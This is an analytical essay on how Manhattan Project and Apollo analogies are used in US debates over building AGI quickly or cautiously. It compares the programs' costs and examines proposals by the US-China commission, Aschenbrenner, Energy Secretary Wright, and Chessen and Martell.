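# Crash-program analogies in AI policy: how the Manhattan Project and Apollo are used to argue for speed and for caution

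## What a crash program is and how a comparison with one works as an argument

A crash program is an emergency effort that spends heavily and pursues several routes at once to reach a set goal as soon as possible. The two best-known examples, both American, are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the moon in 1969. People compare both with artificial intelligence when they argue about how fast it should be developed. Some who want advanced AI sooner cite the bomb project as proof that a determined state can produce a new technology in about three years, while some who want AI slowed cite the arms race that followed.

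### The two programs

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946. Scientists had warned since 1939 that Germany might be working on an atomic weapon. President Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for an American one in January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the work through its Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves. The project had a very clear goal, which was to build a working bomb. A test in New Mexico succeeded in July 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan the next month. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1946.

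The secrecy extended to Congress. Groves later wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions about the project or visiting its sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check for work they knew almost nothing about. This account and most of the figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's 2009 comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

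Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb fuel would work, so Groves paid for several. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium (separated out the rare kind that sustains a chain reaction) by three methods, while Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the cost by site. The largest enrichment plant cost $512 million, its main alternative $478 million and Hanford $390 million. Another $27 million went to heavy-water plants, which were built in case graphite failed in Hanford's reactors and were barely used. Roughly 80 percent of the money paid for making fuel, and only 4 percent for Los Alamos, the laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the weapon. On these figures, the project was more industrial construction than research, and the German program never reached the industrial stage.

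Apollo was a civilian program. President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the country had a chance of beating the Soviets to the moon, and Congress began paying for the program that year, after the Soviet Union had put the first human in space. NASA landed the first crew in July 1969 and the last of six in December 1972. Its budget requests were public, and The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* uses them to reconstruct the program's accounts half a century later. Apollo fits the definition of a crash program a little less well than the Manhattan Project does, because NASA considered several ways of reaching the moon, then chose one in 1962 and put its money into that.

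Apollo still counts as a crash program because the United States paid heavily for speed, funding it "like a race it had to win," as Casey Dreier puts it. By its first landing, Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) projects that Artemis, NASA's current effort to return to the moon, will have cost roughly $105 billion between 2017 and its own first landing.

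Two other episodes often come up in the same arguments. One is the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, which alarmed Americans who had assumed their country led in technology. Within a year, the US government created NASA and the military research agency that became DARPA, and provided new money for science teaching. This is why a "Sputnik moment" now means a rival's success that shocks a country into action.

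The US government began Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get Covid-19 vaccines in months rather than years. The program backed several candidates of different types and paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had finished. Regulators authorized the first vaccines that December.

### What they cost

The Congressional Research Service's figures for the two programs are these:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
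|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years counted | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Share of federal spending, peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP, peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Estimates of the bomb's cost agree fairly well. Wellerstein gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars when adjusted by factory wages. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) puts it at $27 billion in 2024 dollars. A reasonable round figure is $30 billion. The first official estimate, which ran only to 1944, was $148 million. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives an average of $5 billion per bomb, but this figure needs more care because nearly three quarters of the spending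 went on plants that continued to make bombs.

Apollo's cost is harder to pin down. The Planetary Society puts it at $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars, more than three times the Congressional Research Service's figure of $98 billion in 2008 dollars. General prices rose by about half between 2008 and 2025, which would bring the lower figure to roughly $150 billion. The rest of the gap exists because the higher estimate includes ground facilities, salaries and overhead, and uses NASA's own index of aerospace costs, which has risen faster than general prices. Another method is to calculate what a space program would cost if it took the same share of today's economy. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts that at $641 billion in 2019 terms, compared with $264 billion when adjusting only for inflation. Writers can therefore make Apollo's cost look small or enormous while quoting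 their sources accurately.

The number that comes up in the AI debate is 0.4 percent of GDP. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, write that both programs consumed about that much "annually", and that the equivalent today is $100 billion. The Congressional Research Service gives 0.4 percent for the peak year only. (It dates the bomb project's peak to 1946, which looks like a slip. Spending can equal 1 percent of the federal budget and 0.4 percent of GDP at once only if the government is spending around 40 percent of GDP, as it was in 1944 and 1945 and was not in 1946.)

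Averaged over their lifetimes, both programs took about half their peak share of GDP. The Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion was about 0.2 percent of American GDP from 1942 to 1946, which totaled a little over $1 trillion. Dreier's $641 billion for Apollo over fourteen years averages $46 billion a year, also about 0.2 percent of a 2019 economy of some $21 trillion.

The International Monetary Fund forecasts US GDP of $32.64 trillion in 2026, a figure reproduced in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, a peak year would therefore cost about $131 billion now, and an average year about $65 billion. Chessen and Martell's $100 billion is too low for a peak year and too high for an average one. Misreading the peak share of 0.4 percent as the share for every year gives a five-year total of about $650 billion, roughly twice what a program that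 matched the Manhattan Project's share of the economy would cost.

### The form of the argument

An argument from analogy has a source case, which is the past event it draws on, and a target case, which is the present one. Here the source might be the Manhattan Project and the target AI. Laid out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The source case had certain features.
2. The target case has those features too.
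3. In the source case, a course of action led to a certain result.
4. So the same course of action would probably lead to a similar result in the target case.

The fourth line follows only if the shared features are the ones that made the action produce the result. The philosopher Mary Hesse made this condition central in *Models and Analogies in Science* in the 1960s, arguing that a likeness supports a prediction when it has some causal connection with the thing predicted. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann worked on both the atomic bomb and the early computer, but this likeness between the bomb and AI doesn't support any prediction about AI.

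Arguments about policy also need the premise that the result was worth having, which speakers tend to leave unstated because the name of the source case implies it. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, observe that people who invoke an episode as famous as the bomb project or Apollo borrow its authority and its air of success. They add that an analogy also limits how people think, because it commits them to discussing a problem in particular terms. Social scientists call this framing, which means presenting an issue so that some of its features get more attention than others.

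The target here is a proposal that the US government should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as soon as it can. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. One scheme that Cuéllar and colleagues describe grades a system by the share of people it outperforms (half for "competent", 90 percent for "expert", 99 percent for "virtuoso") and by the number of tasks on which it does so. By that measure AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, was superhuman at that one task and not even competent at any other. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. The atomic bomb is a much more natural comparison for someone who expects AGI to become superintelligence within months than for someone who pictures AGI as a very good office worker.

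An advocate of speed can argue as follows. In 1942 an enemy might have been ahead. The American government put money and talent into one program, had a weapon in three years, and saw Japan surrender within days of the second bomb. Today China is a rival in AI, and the United States again has money and talent that it could bring together, so it should start a similar program.

An advocate of restraint also cites the Manhattan Project. Its scientists foresaw an arms race, and in the Franck Report of June 1945 a group of them at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb in war. The government used it anyway, and the arms race followed. AI researchers also foresee dangers, and other people may decide what happens to their work too. The advocate concludes that the researchers should hold back until somebody has worked out how to control it.

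Both speakers have their history right, and more history will not settle their disagreement. The first ends the story in August 1945, while the second continues it into the Cold War. They also disagree about what counts as success. Martin and Halina point out that the Manhattan Project was a straightforward success only if the test is whether the device worked. Each speaker also leaves out something the other relies on. The advocate of restraint omits that it was reasonable in 1942 to fear an enemy bomb, and the advocate of speed omits that this fear turned out to be mistaken.

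Chessen and Martell draw a third conclusion. They point to the bomb project's secrecy, military control and single use, and conclude that the United States should launch a huge AGI program but model it on Apollo instead.

### Checking a comparison

Two books on foreign policy are the usual starting points for judging such arguments. *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May, sets out routines for officials who have little time and already have a historical parallel in mind. The official first separates what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed. Then, for each parallel, the official writes one short list of similarities between then and now and another of differences. The exercise takes minutes and is mostly meant to keep officials from relying on a vivid precedent before they have examined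 it.

One of their cases was itself a crash program. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix in New Jersey, officials thought of the 1918 pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole country, but no pandemic came.

In a 2009 report, the Congressional Research Service made the same kind of comparison at length, this time with federal energy research. Members of Congress wanted a Manhattan Project for energy, and a House bill by that name would have pursued seven technical aims at once, from cheaper biofuel to nuclear fusion. The House rejected it as an amendment that June, by 256 votes to 172. The report compared energy research with the Manhattan Project and Apollo on four points: funding, the sense of threat, the clarity of the goal and the identity of the customer. The funding comparison was useful because energy research had cost more in total than either program, $118 billion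 over 35 years, but had never taken more than about 0.1 percent of GDP in a year. The analogy fit poorly on the other three points. The energy threat was mainly economic, the goals were several and sometimes in conflict, and the eventual buyers were private firms and households, whereas the government had been the only customer for the bomb and the moon rocket. The differences in goals and customers come up almost unchanged in the argument over AI.

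One weakness of lists is that someone has to decide what goes on them. The report credits Apollo with a single clear goal, but NASA's statement, which the report reprints, has five, including scientific exploration and "preeminence in space". A list also doesn't show how much each entry matters. Under Hesse's condition, an entry counts for more if it helped cause the program's outcome.

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders used historical analogies when they decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Khong argued that analogies help policymakers in six ways. Policymakers use them to define the situation, assess the stakes and find possible responses, and then to judge how likely each response is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

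On Khong's account, the Korean War was the most influential analogy in 1965. Lyndon Johnson's advisers concluded from it that a communist North was attacking a South that American troops could save, but that pushing too hard might bring China into the war, as it had in 1950. Those two lessons fit Johnson's decision to send ground troops and bomb by degrees, and they explain why he passed over both harsher and milder options. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued at length that South Vietnam was not South Korea and listed good differences between them, but he lost the argument.

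Khong concluded that leaders do use historical analogies to make decisions. Skeptics had long held that leaders decide on other grounds and cite history afterwards to sell the decision, but Khong found the same analogies in private memoranda and meetings, where leaders had no public to persuade. He also concluded that leaders often use analogies badly, choosing a case that superficially resembles the present and holding on to it as contrary evidence comes in.

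The call for a Manhattan Project for AI does all six jobs. It describes the situation as a race, puts national survival at stake, and proposes a state program as the response. It suggests the program is likely to succeed, since the original took three years, and morally justified, since the original enemy was Nazi Germany. It also implies that the danger lies in coming second. It is harder to know whether officials reason this way about AI in private than it was for Vietnam, because the record of the comparison so far consists mostly of speeches, reports and articles.

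### How the comparison entered the AI debate

That record is short. Martin and Halina found the comparison already common in talk about DeepMind, the London company that set out to build AGI, and the news report they link to dates from January 2014, when Google was buying the company. A military version followed at a 2018 conference where DARPA announced $2 billion for AI over five years. Ron Brachman, who had once run the agency's work on cognitive systems, said there that it would probably take a Manhattan Project to give an AI system the competence of a three-year-old. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, called in *The Hill*, a newspaper that covers Congress, for a crash effort.

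These calls came from researchers speaking at conferences, and the goal was a toddler's competence. Six years later, in November 2024, an official report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. In February 2025 Secretary of Energy Chris Wright, whose department inherited the bomb project's laboratories, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting one of them, Oak Ridge. In November 2025 President Trump's executive order on the Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to scientific research, compared the program's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project.

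By September 2026, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026), the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons was ubiquitous in government rhetoric and had apparently won out over at least fifty rival analogies. Gibbons thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy. People who want AI under international control also use it, but they tend to start the story later, with the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

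## The case for racing to AGI with a new Manhattan Project

The official version of this case is about 130 words long and is the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024). The commission asks Congress to create and fund an AGI program. It also asks Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem."

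Both steps deal with practical obstacles. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, and few companies will build a multibillion-dollar data center for a customer whose budget may disappear within a year. DX is the higher of two priority ratings for government orders. A company must fill a DX order before any other, so if a data center and a hospital are waiting for the same transformer, the data center gets it.

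All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but the vote covered the whole document, not just this item. They set no budget, deadline or lead agency. Their goal is also less clearly defined than Groves's was, because everyone knew what a working bomb would do. They define AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." A system that only matched people would meet the first condition but not the second, so the definition conflates AGI with superintelligence.

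### The commissioners' reasons

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, explained the proposal to Reuters. As Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Helberg argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that China "is racing towards AGI." His one practical suggestion was faster permits for data centers, because a lack of energy infrastructure was holding back the training of large models.

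The commissioners found that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and that China was advancing quickly. They were therefore urging the country in the lead to speed up, whereas the Americans in 1942 thought they might be behind.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who first proposed the program, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China may surprise it at any time and shouldn't count on intelligence agencies for warning. At a hearing covered by The Washington Times (2024), he said the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got AGI first. On this view, it is better to risk wasting money on an unnecessary race than to risk the permanent harm of failing to race when it was necessary. The argument is serious, and close to the one that moved Roosevelt's scientists, who had no proof of a German bomb either.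 Its weakness is that hardly any evidence about China could count against it, because Kuiken already expects an absence of alarming news.

The argument also treats the expense as the main drawback of racing. When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks "along the way" and said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His reply did not address whether anyone could control it. He was equally brisk about the fear of starting an arms race, telling a Washington audience that one was already under way.

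At the same event, according to The Washington Times (2025), Kuiken put the program's cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. Five years at the Manhattan Project's average share of the economy would cost about $325 billion today, so Kuiken's program would be only 3 to 9 percent as large. His figure makes sense only if companies pay for most of the work themselves. Kuiken sees the program as a set of contracts with AI companies, and he describes the Manhattan Project and Apollo in the same way. He is right that contractors did much of the work on the bomb (DuPont, for example, built and ran Hanford), but the government owned the plants and everything they produced.

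### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a government AGI project is coming whatever the Commission recommends. He argued this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series. The chapter closely follows the early history of the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner says a few hundred AI researchers, most of them in San Francisco, see what is coming, much as a few scientists foresaw nuclear weapons in the 1930s. One of those scientists was the physicist Leo Szilard, whose colleagues mocked his appeals to keep nuclear research secret.

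Officials then failed to take the scientists seriously. Szilard drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939, and the government responded by forming a committee on uranium. After months of delay, Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for his research, or about $135,000 in today's money. For months in 1941, the committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible. Szilard believed these delays set the project back at least a year.

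Experimental results won over the skeptical physicists, and the government acted once most of them thought a bomb was close. Aschenbrenner expected evidence about AI to accumulate in a similar way. He predicted systems that would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and agents that would automate much of software engineering by 2027 or 2028. He also expected a frightening demonstration along the way, such as a model helping a novice make a bioweapon or hacking critical systems by itself.

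In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the state finally takes over. He expected officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and to have one running by 2028. The leading companies would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge their efforts, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He doubts that the government would need to nationalize the companies outright, and sees a closer model in the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In a note, he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress knew too little about the original Manhattan Project.

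He uses Covid-19 to illustrate how fast the change could come. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority seemed worried, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

Aschenbrenner describes this as a forecast, but he also spends much of the chapter explaining why a government project would be better than the alternative. He argues that superintelligence would be a weapon, and that nobody would let a chief executive command the nuclear arsenal. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, he says, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also thinks no private company could keep its model weights from Chinese spies without the intelligence agencies' help.

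Aschenbrenner's safety argument treats speed as a means to caution. He argues that competing companies would risk falling behind if they stopped over a worrying test result, but a single project with a clear lead could "spend some" of that lead on a delay of several months. It could also enforce rules on other countries while offering them a share of the benefits, much as the United States did with civilian nuclear power in the 1950s. He admits he isn't confident that a government would do any of this well, but he thinks startups would do worse.

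People remember Szilard because the bomb worked, which makes him an unreliable precedent. Many scientists have warned of imminent breakthroughs that never came, and the officials who ignored them were right. Aschenbrenner also has a stake in the outcome, since he founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). His forecast of a government takeover could still come true, but in late 2026 the frontier companies remain separate and compete with one another.

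### Wright's "Manhattan Project 2"

Energy Secretary Chris Wright uses the comparison for a much looser arrangement. At Oak Ridge, he named China as the adversary and said the United States had to win, as it had the first time. But WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reported that he saw the government's job as helping industry "run fast and hard" and keeping barriers out of its way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, stood beside him. The two also visited a session where government scientists tried out AI companies' models, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*.

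Wright gives his fullest account of the original Manhattan Project in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Chris Wright Delivers Welcome Remarks to DOE Staff*. He told his staff that the world's greatest scientists and engineers had worked together for three years to create a weapon that won the war, kept the peace afterwards and then won the Cold War. Advocates of speed usually end the story in August 1945, but Wright extends it to the end of the Cold War and still presents it as a victory. He does not mention the Soviet bomb of 1949, which ended the American monopoly after four years.

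In July 2025 Wright went further and wrote that the AI race "is the second Manhattan project," The Hill reported in *Trump Energy secretary*. If the race itself is the project, it has no director, budget or site. President Trump announced $92 billion of private investment in data centers and energy that same day, and all of it would count under Wright's definition. The Department of Energy's own Genesis Mission is also spread widely, with 297 projects on AI for science in its first year, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

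### The argument in premises

Wright, Aschenbrenner and the commissioners want different things from the government, but they share most of an argument:

1. AGI will give decisive power to the country that has it first.
2. A hostile rival may get it first.
3. Money and coordination on a national scale would bring it sooner.
4. So the state should mobilize to build it.

The conclusion follows only if the state can supply money or coordination that companies can't, and if the winner will be able to control what it has built. Aschenbrenner defends both assumptions at length. Wright's version hardly depends on the first, since he mainly wants the government to remove obstacles.

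The claim about decisive power assumes that AGI would speed up everything else, including weapons research and further work on AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could settle a war. *Two Loops* (2026), a later paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how China could build a lasting advantage even without the best chips, by using open-weight models throughout its factories and collecting the data. If power comes from wide use in this way, reaching AGI first matters less.

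Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes a case for speed that does not depend on AGI giving its first owner much of an advantage. In her contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that the danger lies mostly in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals have and may miscalculate. A faster program would shorten that period.

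Advocates of racing to AGI invoke the Manhattan Project because it was urgent and enormous, united scientists, soldiers and companies behind one goal, and ended in victory. They say much less about the German program that never got far, or about the spies who passed the American project's secrets to Moscow. They also tend to skip the years before 1942, when physicists made the discoveries that the project later used. Those years matter a great deal for the claim that money would bring AGI sooner.

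### When money is enough

Funding helps most when researchers already know what to build. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when AI had reached that point. They wrote that if the United States had devoted 40 percent of its GDP to military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature for anyone to know what to spend the money on. By 1942, physicists had divided the problem into parts that separate teams could work on at the same time, such as enriching uranium and designing explosive lenses.

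Levin and Maas say a problem divided in this way has a large "surface area." They call the period when a huge engineering effort could finish the job in a few years the "runway." In 2020 they thought AGI most likely had a runway that the field had not yet reached. They allowed that the field might already be there, if enlarging systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, was enough. They also allowed that a runway might never appear, because one cheap and unpredictable idea could complete the work at once.

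Governments can misjudge when the science is ready for a crash program. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what people would now call AGI, but it had underestimated how much basic science was still missing. Levin and Maas reply that nine premature attempts would not stop a tenth from succeeding, which is true, but someone would still have to pay for the nine failures.

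They proposed six signs that the runway was near:

- a list of smaller problems whose solutions would add up to AGI
- a known relationship between the resources that go in and the results that come out
- progress that depends more on equipment than on rare talent
- several approaches that teams can try in parallel
- fast feedback from experiments
- unusual behavior by companies and governments that know more than they publish

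The behavior of companies has changed the most. In 2020 no AI lab had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, and Levin and Maas took this as evidence that AGI was still out of reach. They reasoned that if any lab could make a convincing case, the big technology companies would be paying for it. They also assumed that the private sector could not spend on anything like the scale of the Manhattan Project. Those companies are now paying, and The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the yearly commitment to Stargate, a data-center venture led by OpenAI and its partners, at roughly $100 billion.

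AI progress through 2026 supports the same conclusion. General-purpose models now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Much of this came from more computing power, as the optimists of 2020 predicted. It also took new training methods, particularly reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) on problems whose answers a computer can check. But researchers found those methods while scaling up, without stopping for a decade of basic theory. Code and mathematics also provide the fast feedback that Levin and Maas were looking for. Running a company or a laboratory gives much slower feedback, so more funding may not speed up progress there as easily.

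Levin and Maas wanted a goal about as clear as detonating a bomb or landing on the moon, but nobody has yet broken AGI down into smaller problems in that way. As Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 473*, the policy research organization RAND has proposed a strategy in which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown.

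The claim that money speeds up AI development is much stronger than it was in 2020. More money will almost certainly lead to more capable systems. It is harder to say whether it can produce AGI by a particular date, which is close to what a crash program needs.

Levin and Maas feared that a race to AGI could compromise safety, and did not argue for one. They worried that once a government believed it could sprint to AGI, it would assume its rivals could too and start immediately, even if it wasn't sure the sprint would succeed. On their account, stronger evidence that funding could produce AGI makes the situation more dangerous.

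### How much a national project could buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate how much a national project could accelerate AI. They neither recommend nor predict such a project. They estimate that if the government pooled the country's AI chips and spent at the rate of the great crash programs, it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. The number of operations is the usual measure of the computing used to train a model. This run would use about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times as much as the largest run up to mid-2025.

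One of their calculations starts with a budget of $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, then assume that each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second and that this improves by 30 percent a year. They also assume that the chips run for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed and that less precise arithmetic doubles the output. The result is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. In their other calculation, they project Nvidia's sales of AI chips in the United States and assume that one project can use most of them, which gives about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

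The budget is generous for a project named after the Manhattan Project. It equals 0.8 percent of GDP, which is what all of NASA received at the height of Apollo and twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. Berg and Ho also apply the 0.8 percent to every year. With the Manhattan Project's average share of about 0.2 percent, their formula gives roughly 3 × 10²⁸ operations, which is 1,400 times GPT-4 and still about 75 times the largest training run of mid-2025.

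Electricity seems to be less of an obstacle than many people assume. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7, but developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also give the project's orders priority under the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, as the wartime AAA rating did for the bomb project. This priority is probably the part of the Commission's proposal that would make the most immediate difference.

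Berg and Ho conclude that a national project could put training runs about two years ahead of their existing growth trend. Pooling chips alone would account for about one of those years, because it would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. They also found that the spending they assumed was in line with the existing trend in Nvidia's sales. Much of what a government could add, then, is the power to make competitors pool their chips. That supports Aschenbrenner's merger more than Kuiken's $30 billion or Wright's promise to remove barriers.

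A drawback of pooling is that a single giant training run would commit most of the country's AI chips to one design, whereas Groves could back several ways of making bomb fuel at once. A project could divide the chips among several designs, but its largest run would then be smaller and its lead shorter.

Berg and Ho also point out that each increase in scale requires trial runs, which take time however much money is available. They suggest this is part of why GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, took longer than expected. They add that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could cut off the supply just when the government most wanted it. Their estimate is also of computing power, and two extra years' growth in computing power might not bring AGI two years closer. Even if it did, the value of those two years would depend on how much power AGI gives the first country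 to have it. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead could decide a war, while someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, would consider it a modest gain for the effort of merging an industry.

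## The case for a different kind of program: Apollo's openness, or safety as the goal

Chessen and Martell want a huge federal program for AGI, even though they expect AI to spread gradually through the economy. Chessen is a former diplomat who works on the geopolitics of AGI at RAND, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They think it is dangerous to imagine AGI as a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence decides a conflict. They expect a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy, so they think the country that applies AI best will gain more than the country that invents it. They agree with the Commission that there should be a national effort, but think it chose the wrong one to copy.

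### Apollo as the model

Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo to the bomb project because it was public and civilian, and because its guidance and propulsion technology had both civilian and military uses. Apollo also paid for education. Martell's mother earned a mathematics degree in 1962 on an Apollo-related scholarship.

Their own program has seven parts. Two would spread AI through society. In one, the government would pay for AI education and for offices that help small businesses adopt AI, like the agricultural extension offices that advise farmers, and in the other it would back particular applications in teaching, health care, public administration and cyber defense. Three more would pay for alternatives to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), work on safety and security, and a national store of data that includes records of how experts solve problems. The last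 two are a rapid expansion of power generation, especially nuclear, and diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating.

This list is sensible but doesn't look much like Apollo. Anyone with a television could tell whether NASA had reached the moon, but nobody will be able to name the day AI finished spreading through the economy. A closer precedent for much of the program is the extension offices, which Congress has funded nationally since 1914 without expecting their work to end.

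Chessen and Martell say the choice of model would affect how Americans regard AI and how China responds. They point to nuclear power, which by their count has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but still lost the public's trust, partly because of its association with the bomb. They think a secret, centralized, military AGI project would arouse the same suspicion. They also warn that it could set off a militarized race that the United States might lose, since AI now depends on power plants and data centers, which China builds very quickly. They argue that a program presented as peaceful science would lower the risk of conflict.

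The nuclear example is weaker than it looks. The association with the bomb may have contributed to the collapse in American reactor orders, but it doesn't explain the timing. Utilities ordered most of their reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s, a generation after Hiroshima, when the technology's origins were already well known. Orders then collapsed as costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed, and the accident at Three Mile Island followed in 1979.

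### What Apollo's record supports

Apollo was an open program, but polls from the period offer little evidence that openness won it public support. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, Launius (2003) collected these surveys and found only one in which a majority of Americans thought Apollo worth its cost, with 53 percent saying so at the time of the first landing in July 1969. Throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 percent said the government was spending too much on space. A Harris survey in April 1970, cited in The New Atlantis, found that a majority still opposed the program in retrospect. Launius concludes that the government went to the moon for Cold War reasons and that the public went along with it.

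Americans have viewed NASA itself much more favorably. In surveys from 1978 to 1999, more than 70 percent had a favorable impression of the space program. Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?* reports a 2026 Ipsos poll, taken just after the launch of Artemis II, in which 80 percent viewed NASA favorably and 62 percent thought the benefits of sending people into space were worth the cost. An open program may therefore earn lasting goodwill for its agency without persuading taxpayers at the time. This gives Chessen and Martell some support, but they need people to adopt AI, while Apollo could succeed without the public using its rockets.

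Apollo was also a race, much like the one they want to avoid. In 1961, Kennedy asked advisers for "a space program which promises dramatic results in which we could win," according to GW Magazine. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* covers a conversation Kennedy recorded with the agency's administrator, James Webb, in November 1962. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system" and that this was why the United States was going. He added, "I'm not that interested in space." By then Apollo had the DX rating that the Commission wants for AI.

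The officials at that meeting were discussing whether to spend roughly another $400 million to bring the landing forward. Webb resisted, partly because an all-out push on crewed flights could take resources from other projects that Apollo needed, such as the Surveyor probes that would test the lunar surface. More money probably wouldn't have helped, because the landing date eventually depended on the lunar module, and extra funding could not have solved its technical problems any sooner.

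In 1962 the Soviet Union had not committed to a Moon landing. The historian John Logsdon said in a talk covered by Seattle Astronomy (2015) that as late as September 1963 the United States "was racing only itself."

Kennedy twice proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together, first to Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961 and then at the United Nations in September 1963. Khrushchev showed no interest the first time. Accounts of his response to the second offer differ. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev and his son Sergei, an engineer, agreed that a joint program would save money and protect Soviet prestige, though some historians think Khrushchev suspected a ploy to open up Soviet society and its technology. In Logsdon's account, advisers talked Khrushchev out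 of it because cooperation would have revealed that the Soviets couldn't yet launch a lunar mission. Kennedy died two months after the second offer.

This history counts against the claim about China. Apollo was public and civilian, and President Kennedy wanted to share it, but the Soviet Union still held back, perhaps because openness would have exposed its weakness. Chessen and Martell could fairly answer that the moon race at least stayed peaceful, although both countries were building nuclear missiles at the same time.

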